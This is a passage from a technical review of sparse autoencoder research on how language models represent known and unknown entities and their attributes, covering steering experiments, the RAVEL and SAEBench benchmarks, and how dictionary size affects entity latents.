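In Ferrando and colleagues' examples, the known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and the film title "20 Angry Men".

"Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" end in the same word, so the latents can't be responding to the last word alone. Attention has to bring in the colour from earlier in the title. "Turquoise" is a correctly spelled English word, so the title is odd only as the name of a Beatles song. The model has no facts to recall about such a song, but it has probably rarely seen the phrase either, so the pair is equally consistent with a latent for missing knowledge and a latent for unfamiliar phrases.

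The misspelling "Michael Joordan" could be more informative. If Gemma can still say that he played basketball, the unknown-entity latent is firing on someone the model can recall facts about, which would suggest that the latent tracks spelling rather than whether the model knows the person. If Gemma can't, the example fits both explanations. Yona and colleagues' work on entity cells makes the first outcome plausible, since most misspellings of "Barack Obama" kept the same top neuron, although they tested a different model, Qwen2.5-7B.

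Ferrando and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the latents only measure how predictable a token is. The last word of a famous title, for example, is usually easy to predict from the words before it. On a broad sample of web text, they compared each latent's activation on a token with the probability the model had given that token before reading it. The correlations in Gemma 2 2B were 0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent. The largest correlation in the other two models was 0.062.

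A correlation of 0.067 is less negligible than it looks, because the known-entity latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a latent that rarely fires can't correlate strongly with something that varies on every token. If the latent were simply on or off, a difference of one standard deviation in predictability would produce a correlation of only about 0.08. The result for the unknown-entity latent is more convincing, although Ferrando and colleagues note that the tokens where such latents fire tend to be somewhat less predictable than average. Comparing only the final tokens of names would be a more direct test.

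### Steering a chat model with latents from its base model

Gemma 2 has a base model, which continues text, and a chat model, which was trained further to answer questions and to decline when it lacks information. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base model, using dictionaries trained on it, and then used those latents to steer the chat model.

They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the question. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

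- Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four types of entity.
- Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. In one example, the model made up facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss.
- Removing the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals.

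Ferrando and colleagues also steered with ten random latents as a control. The third result is the best evidence that the chat model ordinarily relies on the direction, because it doesn't depend on pushing an activation beyond its normal range. But the edit removes the direction at every token and layer, so it tests more than the latent's activity on names.

The effect of steering also depended on its strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. Steered at strengths of 200 to 400, the model said it lacked the information. At 500, which is within the main experiment's range of 400 to 550, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 700, it asked for the correct spelling of his name, and from 800 to 1,000 it changed the name to "Leo Barnhart". One example isn't enough to establish what the direction represents, but asking for a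 different spelling would fit a signal that a name looks wrong.

The latents also affected how much later attention heads attended to the name. Two heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, extract attributes such as a player's team or a song's genre, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, while adding the known-entity direction increased it.

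To see whether the change was larger than any latent would produce, Ferrando and colleagues compared each top latent with ten random ones, using 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the top latent had a significantly stronger effect in the expected direction:

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
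| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-ranked unknown-entity latent passed nine of the ten comparisons, so the latent that best separates known from unknown names does not always have the strongest effect. The effects on refusal were also weaker in the two larger models. Steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals in Llama 3.1 8B.

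Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction weakened that preference for known entities, and adding the known-entity direction strengthened it slightly for unknown ones. The latents have some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge, though those answers are unreliable.

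### Familiar and unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a similar distinction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoder latents. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is an unknown name, and the model apologised, saying it could not find a record of him. "Unknown name" latents and more general "can't answer" latents promoted this answer.

The "can't answer" latents appear to be on by default when a user asks the model something. A name's individual tokens and a generic latent for first names activate the "unknown name" latents. When the question is about Michael Jordan, latents specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" latents, which suppress the refusal. An "unknown name" latent may therefore mean only that the text contains a name and that no latent has marked it as familiar. The model would not need to represent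 its ignorance of each obscure person separately.

Interventions supported most of this account. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" latents for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. But activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make it refuse to answer about Jordan. By contrast, Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which steering Gemma 2 2B with one unknown-entity latent made it refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. The interventions on Haiku also had to be much stronger than the latents' ordinary activations, so the account is probably incomplete.

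A forum post, *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, describes a partial replication in the base version of Gemma, also with transcoders. The author found 4,697 latents that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and switched them on in the prompt about Batkin. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 8.7% at normal strength and to 12.5% at double strength, where "basketball" became the top prediction. At five times normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

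This result differs from Haiku's random sport. The 4,697 latents presumably include many that represent facts about Jordan, so boosting them supplies the answer itself rather than isolating a general signal that the model knows somebody.

Ablations in the same study give little support to the idea of a small, shared set of known-entity latents. Ablating all 4,697 Jordan latents lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but ablating the same number of random latents caused almost as large a drop. Another 106 latents were active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. Ablating them had an effect of 1.8%, compared with an average of 7.0% for random latents.

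The author concludes that the 106 latents are not specific to recognising entities. However, the random set used for comparison contained 535 latents, and the 106 had a slightly larger effect per latent. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a recognition signal, especially as a base model has no trained refusal behaviour for such a signal to control.

### Knowledge, fame or a familiar string

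The examples so far fit at least three explanations. A known-entity latent might track whether the model can recall facts about the entity, how famous it is, or whether its name is a familiar sequence of tokens. The three are usually correlated, because a famous person's name appears often in the training data, along with many facts about them.

The problem is worse when the unknown entities are invented. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) searches for recognition latents using synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as its unknown entities. A latent could separate these from known entities by detecting made-up combinations of names, even if it carries no information about what the model knows.

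Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried to separate the oddness of a name from its unfamiliarity. The study tested four Polish models on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each type had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 with plausible invented names. Brzezinka used linear probes and measures of how concentrated the activity was among a layer's neurons, rather than SAE latents. Brzezinka took the main readings at the last token of the prompt, because a rare string of letters could distort the activations at the name.

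The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random pair, one from each group, in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For athletes, the best concentration measure separated:

- famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the model
- obscure real names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

Invented names can't explain the first result, since all the people were real. The second suggests that the activations also carry some information about whether a name is plausible, or that the models were partly familiar with the obscure athletes. Neither result separates an athlete's fame from the models' knowledge of them, because the models were most likely to know about the famous athletes.

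The models' answers do show a gap between familiarity and reliable knowledge. The familiarity signal was already near its maximum in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Yet that model answered correctly in all five attempts for none of the 42 famous athletes under a strict standard, and for six under a more lenient one. The 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19 under the strict standard and 33 under the lenient one. The models also made almost no use of the signal to decline or qualify answers. They refused twice and hedged once across 2,520 answers about athletes.

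Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, studied wrong answers about subjects for which a model has strong associations. For example, a model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training data. To identify such errors, they checked whether blocking attention to the subject changed the model's prediction more than it did on average for correct answers.

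In Llama 3 8B, the activation vectors at the subject were about as long for errors based on associations as for correct answers. They were up to about 5% shorter for errors that did not depend on the subject. Both correct answers and errors based on associations were much more common for popular subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct and 1% were errors of this kind, compared with 52% and 14% among the most viewed. If known-entity latents follow the same pattern, they will fire on popular subjects even when the model is about to give a wrong answer.

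A simpler reason to expect this in sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in" is that the model reads "Obama" before the words that show which fact comes next. A latent at "Obama" can therefore reflect how much the model knows about Obama in general, but it can't depend on whether the model knows his birthplace.

This can go wrong even when the question comes first. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a famous paper he did not write. Several "known entity" and "known answer" latents were weakly active, and when the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model had apparently recognised the name without knowing the requested fact.

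Fame is harder to rule out. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used OLMo, a family of models with public training data, to count how often entities appeared in that data. The counts correlated strongly with popularity on Wikipedia. When the models compared the popularity of two entities, their answers agreed more closely with the counts than with the Wikipedia figures. Where training data is available, these counts are therefore a better control for fame than page views.

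Certain unusual names would help to tell the explanations apart. The table shows which latent should fire on each under the three explanations:

| Name | Tracks recall | Tracks fame | Tracks the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled famous name that the model can still answer questions about | Known | Known | Unknown |
| A common full name that belongs to nobody the model can describe | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
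| An obscure person about whom the model can recall several facts | Known | Unknown | Unclear |

Ferrando and colleagues' data could provide cases of the third kind. Researchers could group entities that appear about equally often in the training data and recompute the separation score within each group. If the latents still separated entities whose facts the model can recall from the rest, fame would be an unlikely explanation. If the scores fell to near zero, the latents would be better described as measures of how often an entity appears in the training data.

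## Latents for single attributes of the subject

A known-entity latent shows at most that the model can recall something about a subject. An attribute latent should show what the model recalls, such as that Kobe Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers or that Paris is in France. The passages on which a latent fires are a poor guide to which attribute it represents, because several labels can fit the same passages. A latent that fires on the names of French cities could represent France, the French language or Western Europe.

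A causal test can distinguish attribute latents. Changing one at the subject's name should change the model's answer to one question about the subject but not to others. If changing a latent on "Paris" makes the model give a different country but the same language, the latent stands for the country.

### The state where Kobe Bryant played basketball

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly continues with "Sacramento". Using their dictionary of about a million latents, they ablated active latents one at a time, at one token at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany", its most likely wrong answer, fell. The five latents with the largest effects respond to:

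- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers.

The Bryant latent is an entity latent, and the capitals latent reflects the question. The other three stand for attributes of Bryant. The prompt doesn't contain the words "California", "Los Angeles" or "Lakers", and nothing before the name points to them, so these latents must depend on information from the name. The California latent usually fires most strongly on text that follows a mention of California, rather than on the word itself. Ablating the latents had a noticeable effect at only some of the tokens where they were active.

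A list of the most active latents would have missed most of these attribute latents. Across the whole prompt, the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, the California latent 97th and a latent for Los Angeles area codes 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

Attribution was a much better guide. It estimates the effect of ablating a latent from the gradient $\mathbf{g}$, which describes how the gap between the scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany" responds to small changes in the activation vector:

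$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

A latent has a high attribution if it is active and its direction favours the right answer. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were also in the top ten for ablation. Attribution is much faster than ablation, which needs a separate run of the model for every active latent at every token.

Templeton and colleagues then asked which team is the biggest rival of the one Bryant played for. The answer is the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had large effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors, but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

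This is close to the pattern the causal test requires, since the California latent affects the answer about the state but not the one about the rival. But in both prompts the question comes before the name, so the model's internal state at "Bryant" can already depend on the question. The California latent may have been inactive in the second prompt, rather than active without affecting the answer. Ablation also shows only that an answer depends on a latent, not that switching on a Texas latent instead would make the model answer "Austin".

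Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked. When they used other wrong answers as the baseline, they sometimes found latents for trivia questions or for places in general. They suspect that these steer the model towards naming a city rather than completing the sentence with something uninformative. For some other prompts, they found mainly latents for the wording of the input or for the output. The example is good evidence that attribute latents exist in this model, but little evidence of how many of a subject's attributes have one.

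### RAVEL and interchange interventions

Huang, Wu and colleagues made the causal test systematic. Their benchmark, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, covers five types of entity:

| Type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, continent, time zone, latitude, longitude |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
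| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

Some prompts ask for one attribute, such as "Paris is in the continent of". Others are Wikipedia sentences that mention the entity without asking about it. The researchers generally keep only questions the model answers correctly, so that a wrong answer after an intervention is probably due to the intervention.

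The test uses interchange interventions, which replace part of the model's state on one prompt with the same part from another prompt. This gives a latent a value that it has on another input, whereas ablation and steering can push it to a value it would never have in that context.

Suppose that $F$ is the set of latents that supposedly represent a city's country. To test whether it can move Paris to Japan without changing the language, researchers would:

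1. run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the latents at "Tokyo"
2. run it on "Paris is in the country of" and record the latents at "Paris"
3. give the latents in $F$ their values from "Tokyo" and leave the others at their values from "Paris"
4. decode the result, put it back into the model at "Paris" and let the model finish the sentence
5. make the same change in "People in Paris speak" and check the language.

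If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at "Paris" and $\mathbf{x}'$ the one at "Tokyo", the vector that goes back into the model is

$$\mathbf{x}_{\mathrm{new}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i \in F} f_i(\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{i \notin F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The possible results include:

| Country | Language | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | French | $F$ controls the country and not the language |
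| Japan | Japanese | $F$ carries more of Tokyo than its country |
| France | French | $F$ does not control the country |

Two scores summarise the results over many pairs of entities. For an attribute $A$, a base entity $E$ (here Paris) and a source entity $E'$ (here Tokyo),

$$\text{Cause}(A, F) = P(\text{answer about } A \text{ is correct for } E')$$

$$\text{Isolation}(A, F) = \text{average over } B \neq A \text{ of } P(\text{answer about } B \text{ is correct for } E)$$

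The disentanglement score is the average of the two. A perfect score is 1. Leaving the model unchanged gives perfect isolation and so scores at least 0.5, which makes that the reasonable minimum rather than 0. This baseline is higher if some pairs share the attribute. For example, when the attribute is continent, "Europe" is the right answer both before and after a swap between Paris and Rome.

The test applies to a set of latents, which may have to be large. The California latent stands for one value of the attribute "state", not for the attribute in general. A set that could change any city's country to any other would probably need latents for every country, although a swap between Paris and Tokyo might involve only those for France and Japan.

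The isolation score also penalises some reasonable answers. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that places Paris in Japan might place it in Asia too. RAVEL counts this as a failure to isolate the country.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, making each change at the last token of the name. The table gives the best disentanglement scores across layers, in per cent:

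| Units swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A learned subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A learned subspace, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Here "neurons" means the individual numbers in the activation vector. The learned subspaces come from distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a few directions that change the chosen answer when swapped. DAS trains on examples of the desired answers, so it is better treated as an estimate of what is achievable than as an equal competitor to an SAE.

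The SAE did no better than leaving the model unchanged. However, Huang and colleagues trained it themselves, with 16,384 latents, on Wikipedia sentences about the entities. They then chose latents that helped a linear classifier predict the attribute, without checking whether those latents affected the model's answer. The low score may be due to how they chose the latents as much as to the dictionary.

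### Countries and continents in GPT-2 small

A better way to choose which latents to swap is to train a mask, a set of on–off switches for the latents. Training adjusts the switches so that the swaps produce the desired answers as often as possible. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) used this method on four public SAEs for that small 2019 model.

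They kept only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model knew. Even with five worked examples in each prompt, only 40 cities qualified. Pairing these gave 1,600 interventions on the country and another 1,600 on the continent, of which they used 20% for testing. The disentanglement scores, in per cent, were:

| Units swapped | Country, layer 1 | Continent, layer 1 | Country, layer 5 | Continent, layer 5 |
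|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end and downstream | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

The Bloom SAE uses plain ReLU and the OpenAI SAE uses TopK. Apollo's training also rewards reconstructions that preserve the model's output. Its second version adds a reward for preserving activations in later layers.

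The high scores for DAS show that the model's activations contain separate directions for country and continent. An SAE whose latents covered the same directions could score equally well, but none scored close to DAS, and only the OpenAI SAE scored as well as the neurons.

Even that result may not reflect any separation between country and continent. At layer 1, the neuron mask for country swapped 89% of the vector, and the model then gave the new country in 96% of cases but kept the old continent in only 46%. The mask for continent swapped 12% of the vector, and the model then kept the old country in 97% of cases and gave the new continent in 48%.

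If slightly under half of the pairs shared a continent, a method that moved the whole city in the first case and nothing in the second would produce much the same accuracies. The OpenAI SAE showed a similar pattern. A score of about 72% on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that either method separated the two attributes.

At layer 1 of the OpenAI SAE, the mask for country swapped roughly 70% of the latents active on a city. A set that includes most of the active latents can't be a good description of one attribute.

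The test was easier because the same cities could appear in training and testing, but harder because GPT-2 small knows little about most cities. The results may not apply to newer models with better dictionaries.

### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for a wider comparison. Their main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The version of RAVEL they used covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel laureates.

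The evaluation used the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled best. For each SAE, a mask was trained on 7,000 examples and tested on 3,000. Latents were transferred only at the last token of the name. A learned subspace combined with a mask scored 0.87, which is a rough ceiling for the SAEs.

Among the seven SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries so general and specific latents can coexist, scored best at an L0 of 40 to 200. Every other design also beat the plain ReLU SAE.

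Scores on RAVEL rose with L0, and the best came at an L0 above 400, well outside the range of 20 to 200 that researchers usually consider most interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an SAE with few active latents has to merge several properties into each one. A short list of latents is easier to read but may separate a subject's attributes less well.

The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Karvonen and colleagues report that most designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs improved. However, the declines they describe in detail are on tests other than RAVEL, so this is weaker evidence about RAVEL. They also trained all the dictionaries on the same amount of data, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage.

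Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary by chance. Chanin ran the test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference between two single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |

The average of 0.706 is clearly better than leaving the model unchanged if few pairs share an attribute, but it is well below the ceiling of 0.87. The cause score varied much more than the combined score, so the isolation score must have tended to rise when the cause score fell. The masks probably differed in how they balanced changing one answer against preserving the others.

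For this reason, a small difference in cause score alone is weak evidence that one SAE is better than another. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs from three random starting points, a different variant had the highest cause score each time. The combined score gave some indication of which variant was better, though the differences were small. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports especially strong cause and isolation results for another SAE design, but a comparison based on one run would need a gap of about 0.075 in cause score to be convincing.

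Chanin checked some other tests using artificial activations whose features were known. He couldn't check RAVEL this way because it needs a language model to answer questions, and the artificial activations don't come from one. RAVEL scores are repeatable, but nobody has confirmed that a higher score means the SAE has found more of the model's real features.

### Comparisons with neurons in newer models

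The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), compares SAE latents with other units in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using public dictionaries for both models. It includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL. Half of the prompts ask about the attribute that the intervention targets, and the other half ask about a different one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best layer:

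| Units swapped | Gemma 2: continent | Gemma 2: country | Gemma 2: language | Llama 3.1: continent | Llama 3.1: country | Llama 3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned subspace (DAS) | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents were one point ahead of neurons in two of the six comparisons and behind in the rest. For countries in Gemma 2, they did slightly worse than swapping the whole vector, which does not separate attributes at all. They did best on continents, and there are far fewer continents than countries or languages.

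These figures aren't directly comparable with those from SAEBench. *MIB* uses different prompts and chooses between the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, so some of its results may describe the model's state after the name.

The comparison is also demanding for SAEs because the researchers already know which attributes they want and have labelled examples of each. An SAE can suggest attributes that nobody thought to look for, as the Lakers and California latents did. Neurons could reach the same RAVEL score without giving readers labels to interpret. But there is only weak evidence that SAE latents are better than neurons for controlling a known attribute.

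### Why an attribute may have no clean latent

Some attributes may be inseparable in the model itself. When Huang and colleagues trained a subspace to change a city's continent, changing the continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Training the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged fixed much of this, but country and language remained difficult to separate, as did latitude and longitude. All five methods that trained on labelled data had trouble with the same pairs, so a better SAE might not help much with them.

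Language and continent were easier to separate, so a strong correlation between attributes isn't always an obstacle. The near-perfect DAS scores in GPT-2 small show that country and continent can have separate directions even though the country determines the continent. For such pairs, the dictionary is more likely to be the problem.

A dictionary may also merge an attribute with an entity in a single latent. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues public SAEs, lists a latent from the Bloom suite with the automatic label "references to the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team and Kobe Bryant". According to Neuronpedia, another latent in the suite, at layer 5, raises the scores of "Lakers", "Bryant" and "Kobe". Swapping such a latent could change both the player and his team. An entity latent may also carry attributes that have no latent of their own.

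The attribute may also be missing from the active latents. If the SAE fails to reconstruct that information, no choice of latents can control it. In Chaudhary and Geiger's study, replacing the model's layer 1 activations with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction cut the model's accuracy on the test prompts to about half, before any swap. The OpenAI SAE preserved 95% of the accuracy.

One way to avoid this loss is to add back the error, the difference $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ between the original vector and its reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on RAVEL and found that it often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02. This is likely because the error at "Paris" still contains information about Paris, which works against the change to Tokyo. They therefore left the error out, so their interventions also discard whatever else it contains.

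An attribute can also be spread over many latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, studied this in image models, where "striped belly" might have one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Small groups of latents consistently matched human labels better than single latents did. Larger dictionaries improved the match, but their latents tended to respond less reliably when only one attribute of an image changed. They concluded that moderate sizes worked best. Because the study used images, it is only indirect evidence about names in text.

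Splitting alone shouldn't necessarily lower a RAVEL score, because the mask can select any number of latents. Consistent with this, *C$^{2}$R* (2026) describes a training penalty that reduced both splitting and absorption (where a general latent fails to fire on particular cases) but left the RAVEL score about the same. But Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting explains why larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. Both views could be right if splitting matters more on tests that limit the number of latents.

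The selected latents can also score well on RAVEL without holding the whole attribute. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can change the answer while others still carry the old value. Ablation is a stricter test in this respect, because removing an attribute completely requires finding every latent that represents it.

Even two well-defined latents can interfere with each other if their directions overlap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains the geometry. If the directions have length 1 and the reconstruction is perfect (ignoring the fixed offset), the reading along latent $i$'s direction is

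$$\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)\, f_j$$

The sum is interference from other active latents. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, which is impossible when the dictionary has more directions than the vector has entries. If the directions for "France" and "French" overlap, switching off the France latent also lowers the reading for French. The language may then change even though the swap did not edit the French latent.

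Finally, researchers may be looking at the wrong layer. In Llama 2 7B, Huang and colleagues could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8, but isolation was only about 0.5 at that layer. It rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the combined score peaked. In GPT-2 small, the DAS score fell after layer 7 because information about the city was moving away from its name. A dictionary can therefore come from a layer too early for the attributes to be separate or too late for them to be at the name. SAEBench's main results cover one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries cover one middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so an attribute without a clean latent in either could still have one at another layer.

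## How entity latents appear and split as the dictionary grows

In a larger dictionary trained on the same layer, some people and places that had no latent of their own gain one, and some broad latents split into several narrower ones. A dictionary that gains latents for more London boroughs clearly covers more places. The benefit of replacing a single San Francisco latent with eleven is less clear, because the model itself may not represent those eleven things separately.

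### Which entities have their own latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries cover families of related concepts. For each concept:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase ending in the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the latents active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each one fires on.
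3. A human rater read the explanations and decided whether any of them singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

A latent for mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail this test. One for mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just pass.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32, in its largest dictionary, which has about 34 million latents. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked and could name tens of streets in many of them, so the model knows about places that have no latent in the dictionary.

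The 60% figure is rough because the test can err in both directions. A borough latent that ranked sixth would count as missing, while a latent for one market in Camden would count as a latent for Camden, because a match to part of the concept is enough. The test also relies on automated explanations and doesn't directly check whether a latent fires on other boroughs.

### How often a name has to appear

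How often a concept appeared in text best predicted whether it had a latent. Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted them in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or not at all lacked one. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency required was similar in all four categories.

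The results fit a simple rule. If $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that actually fire, a concept has about a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency per token is

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

For the three dictionaries, the rule gives:

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | One mention per 1.0 million tokens |
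| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | One mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | One mention per 12 million tokens |

Concepts had an even chance of appearing in the dictionary at frequencies slightly lower than the rule predicts. The probability rises gradually with frequency, following an S-shaped curve when frequency is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide after adjusting for the number of live latents.

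By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a village mentioned once per billion tokens. That is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary here has. If 65% of its latents were also dead, its nominal size would have to be nearly three billion. The training data would also have to grow, in proportion to the number of concepts if an SAE must see each concept some fixed number of times to learn it.

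Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under this law, the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a simple model of how an SAE would allocate its latents. If every feature is either present or absent and needs one latent, an SAE with $N$ latents minimises its loss by covering the $N$ most frequent features. Under Zipf's law, the rarest of those has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also mention Zipf's law, but only as speculation.

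The rule has several limits for the study of names:

- None of the four categories contains people, and all the names are single words. Applying the rule to "Rosalind Franklin" is an extrapolation.
- The count includes only names with a space on each side. It misses a name followed by a comma, and it counts the verb "lead" as the metal.
- The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's own. A rare concept may lack a latent because the SAE seldom saw it, or because Sonnet represents it poorly.
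- The definition of a dead latent is strict for rare entities. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of staying silent in the sample of ten million tokens used to identify dead latents. Some of the "dead" latents in the largest dictionary may therefore be live latents for rare things.

### Identifying an entity that has no latent

An entity without its own latent can still be identifiable from the other latents that fire on it. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and a latent for places in New York state would together be enough to specify New York City. The reconstruction at the name is then the sum of two general directions, and the rest of the model can still identify the city from it.

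A dictionary may need only a few latents to distinguish many places. Five latents, each active for half of the 32 London boroughs, could in principle give every borough a different pattern, since $2^5 = 32$. They might stand for properties such as being north of the Thames or in inner London. Differences in activation strength could distinguish still more places.

A borough's identity may also lie in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In either case, the lack of a Camden latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent Camden.

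### From one San Francisco latent to eleven

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after comparing dictionaries of different sizes for the same one-layer model. In the dictionary with 512 latents, a single latent fired on all text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, three latents together covered roughly the same text. One fired more on letters, another fired more on digits, and the third fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more base64 latents.

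The finer latents usually have decoder directions close to the original latent's. But each dictionary is trained separately, so no latent literally divides. Researchers match latents across dictionaries by comparing their directions or the text they fire on.

Templeton and colleagues report the clearest example of a place latent splitting. Their dictionary of about a million latents has one San Francisco latent, the 4-million dictionary has two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. The number of live latents grew about elevenfold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, so San Francisco latents remained roughly the same share of live latents. We can't tell from one example whether that is typical.

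In the same region, the two larger dictionaries also have a new group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest dictionary has nothing similar, either nearby or among the latents with the closest directions.

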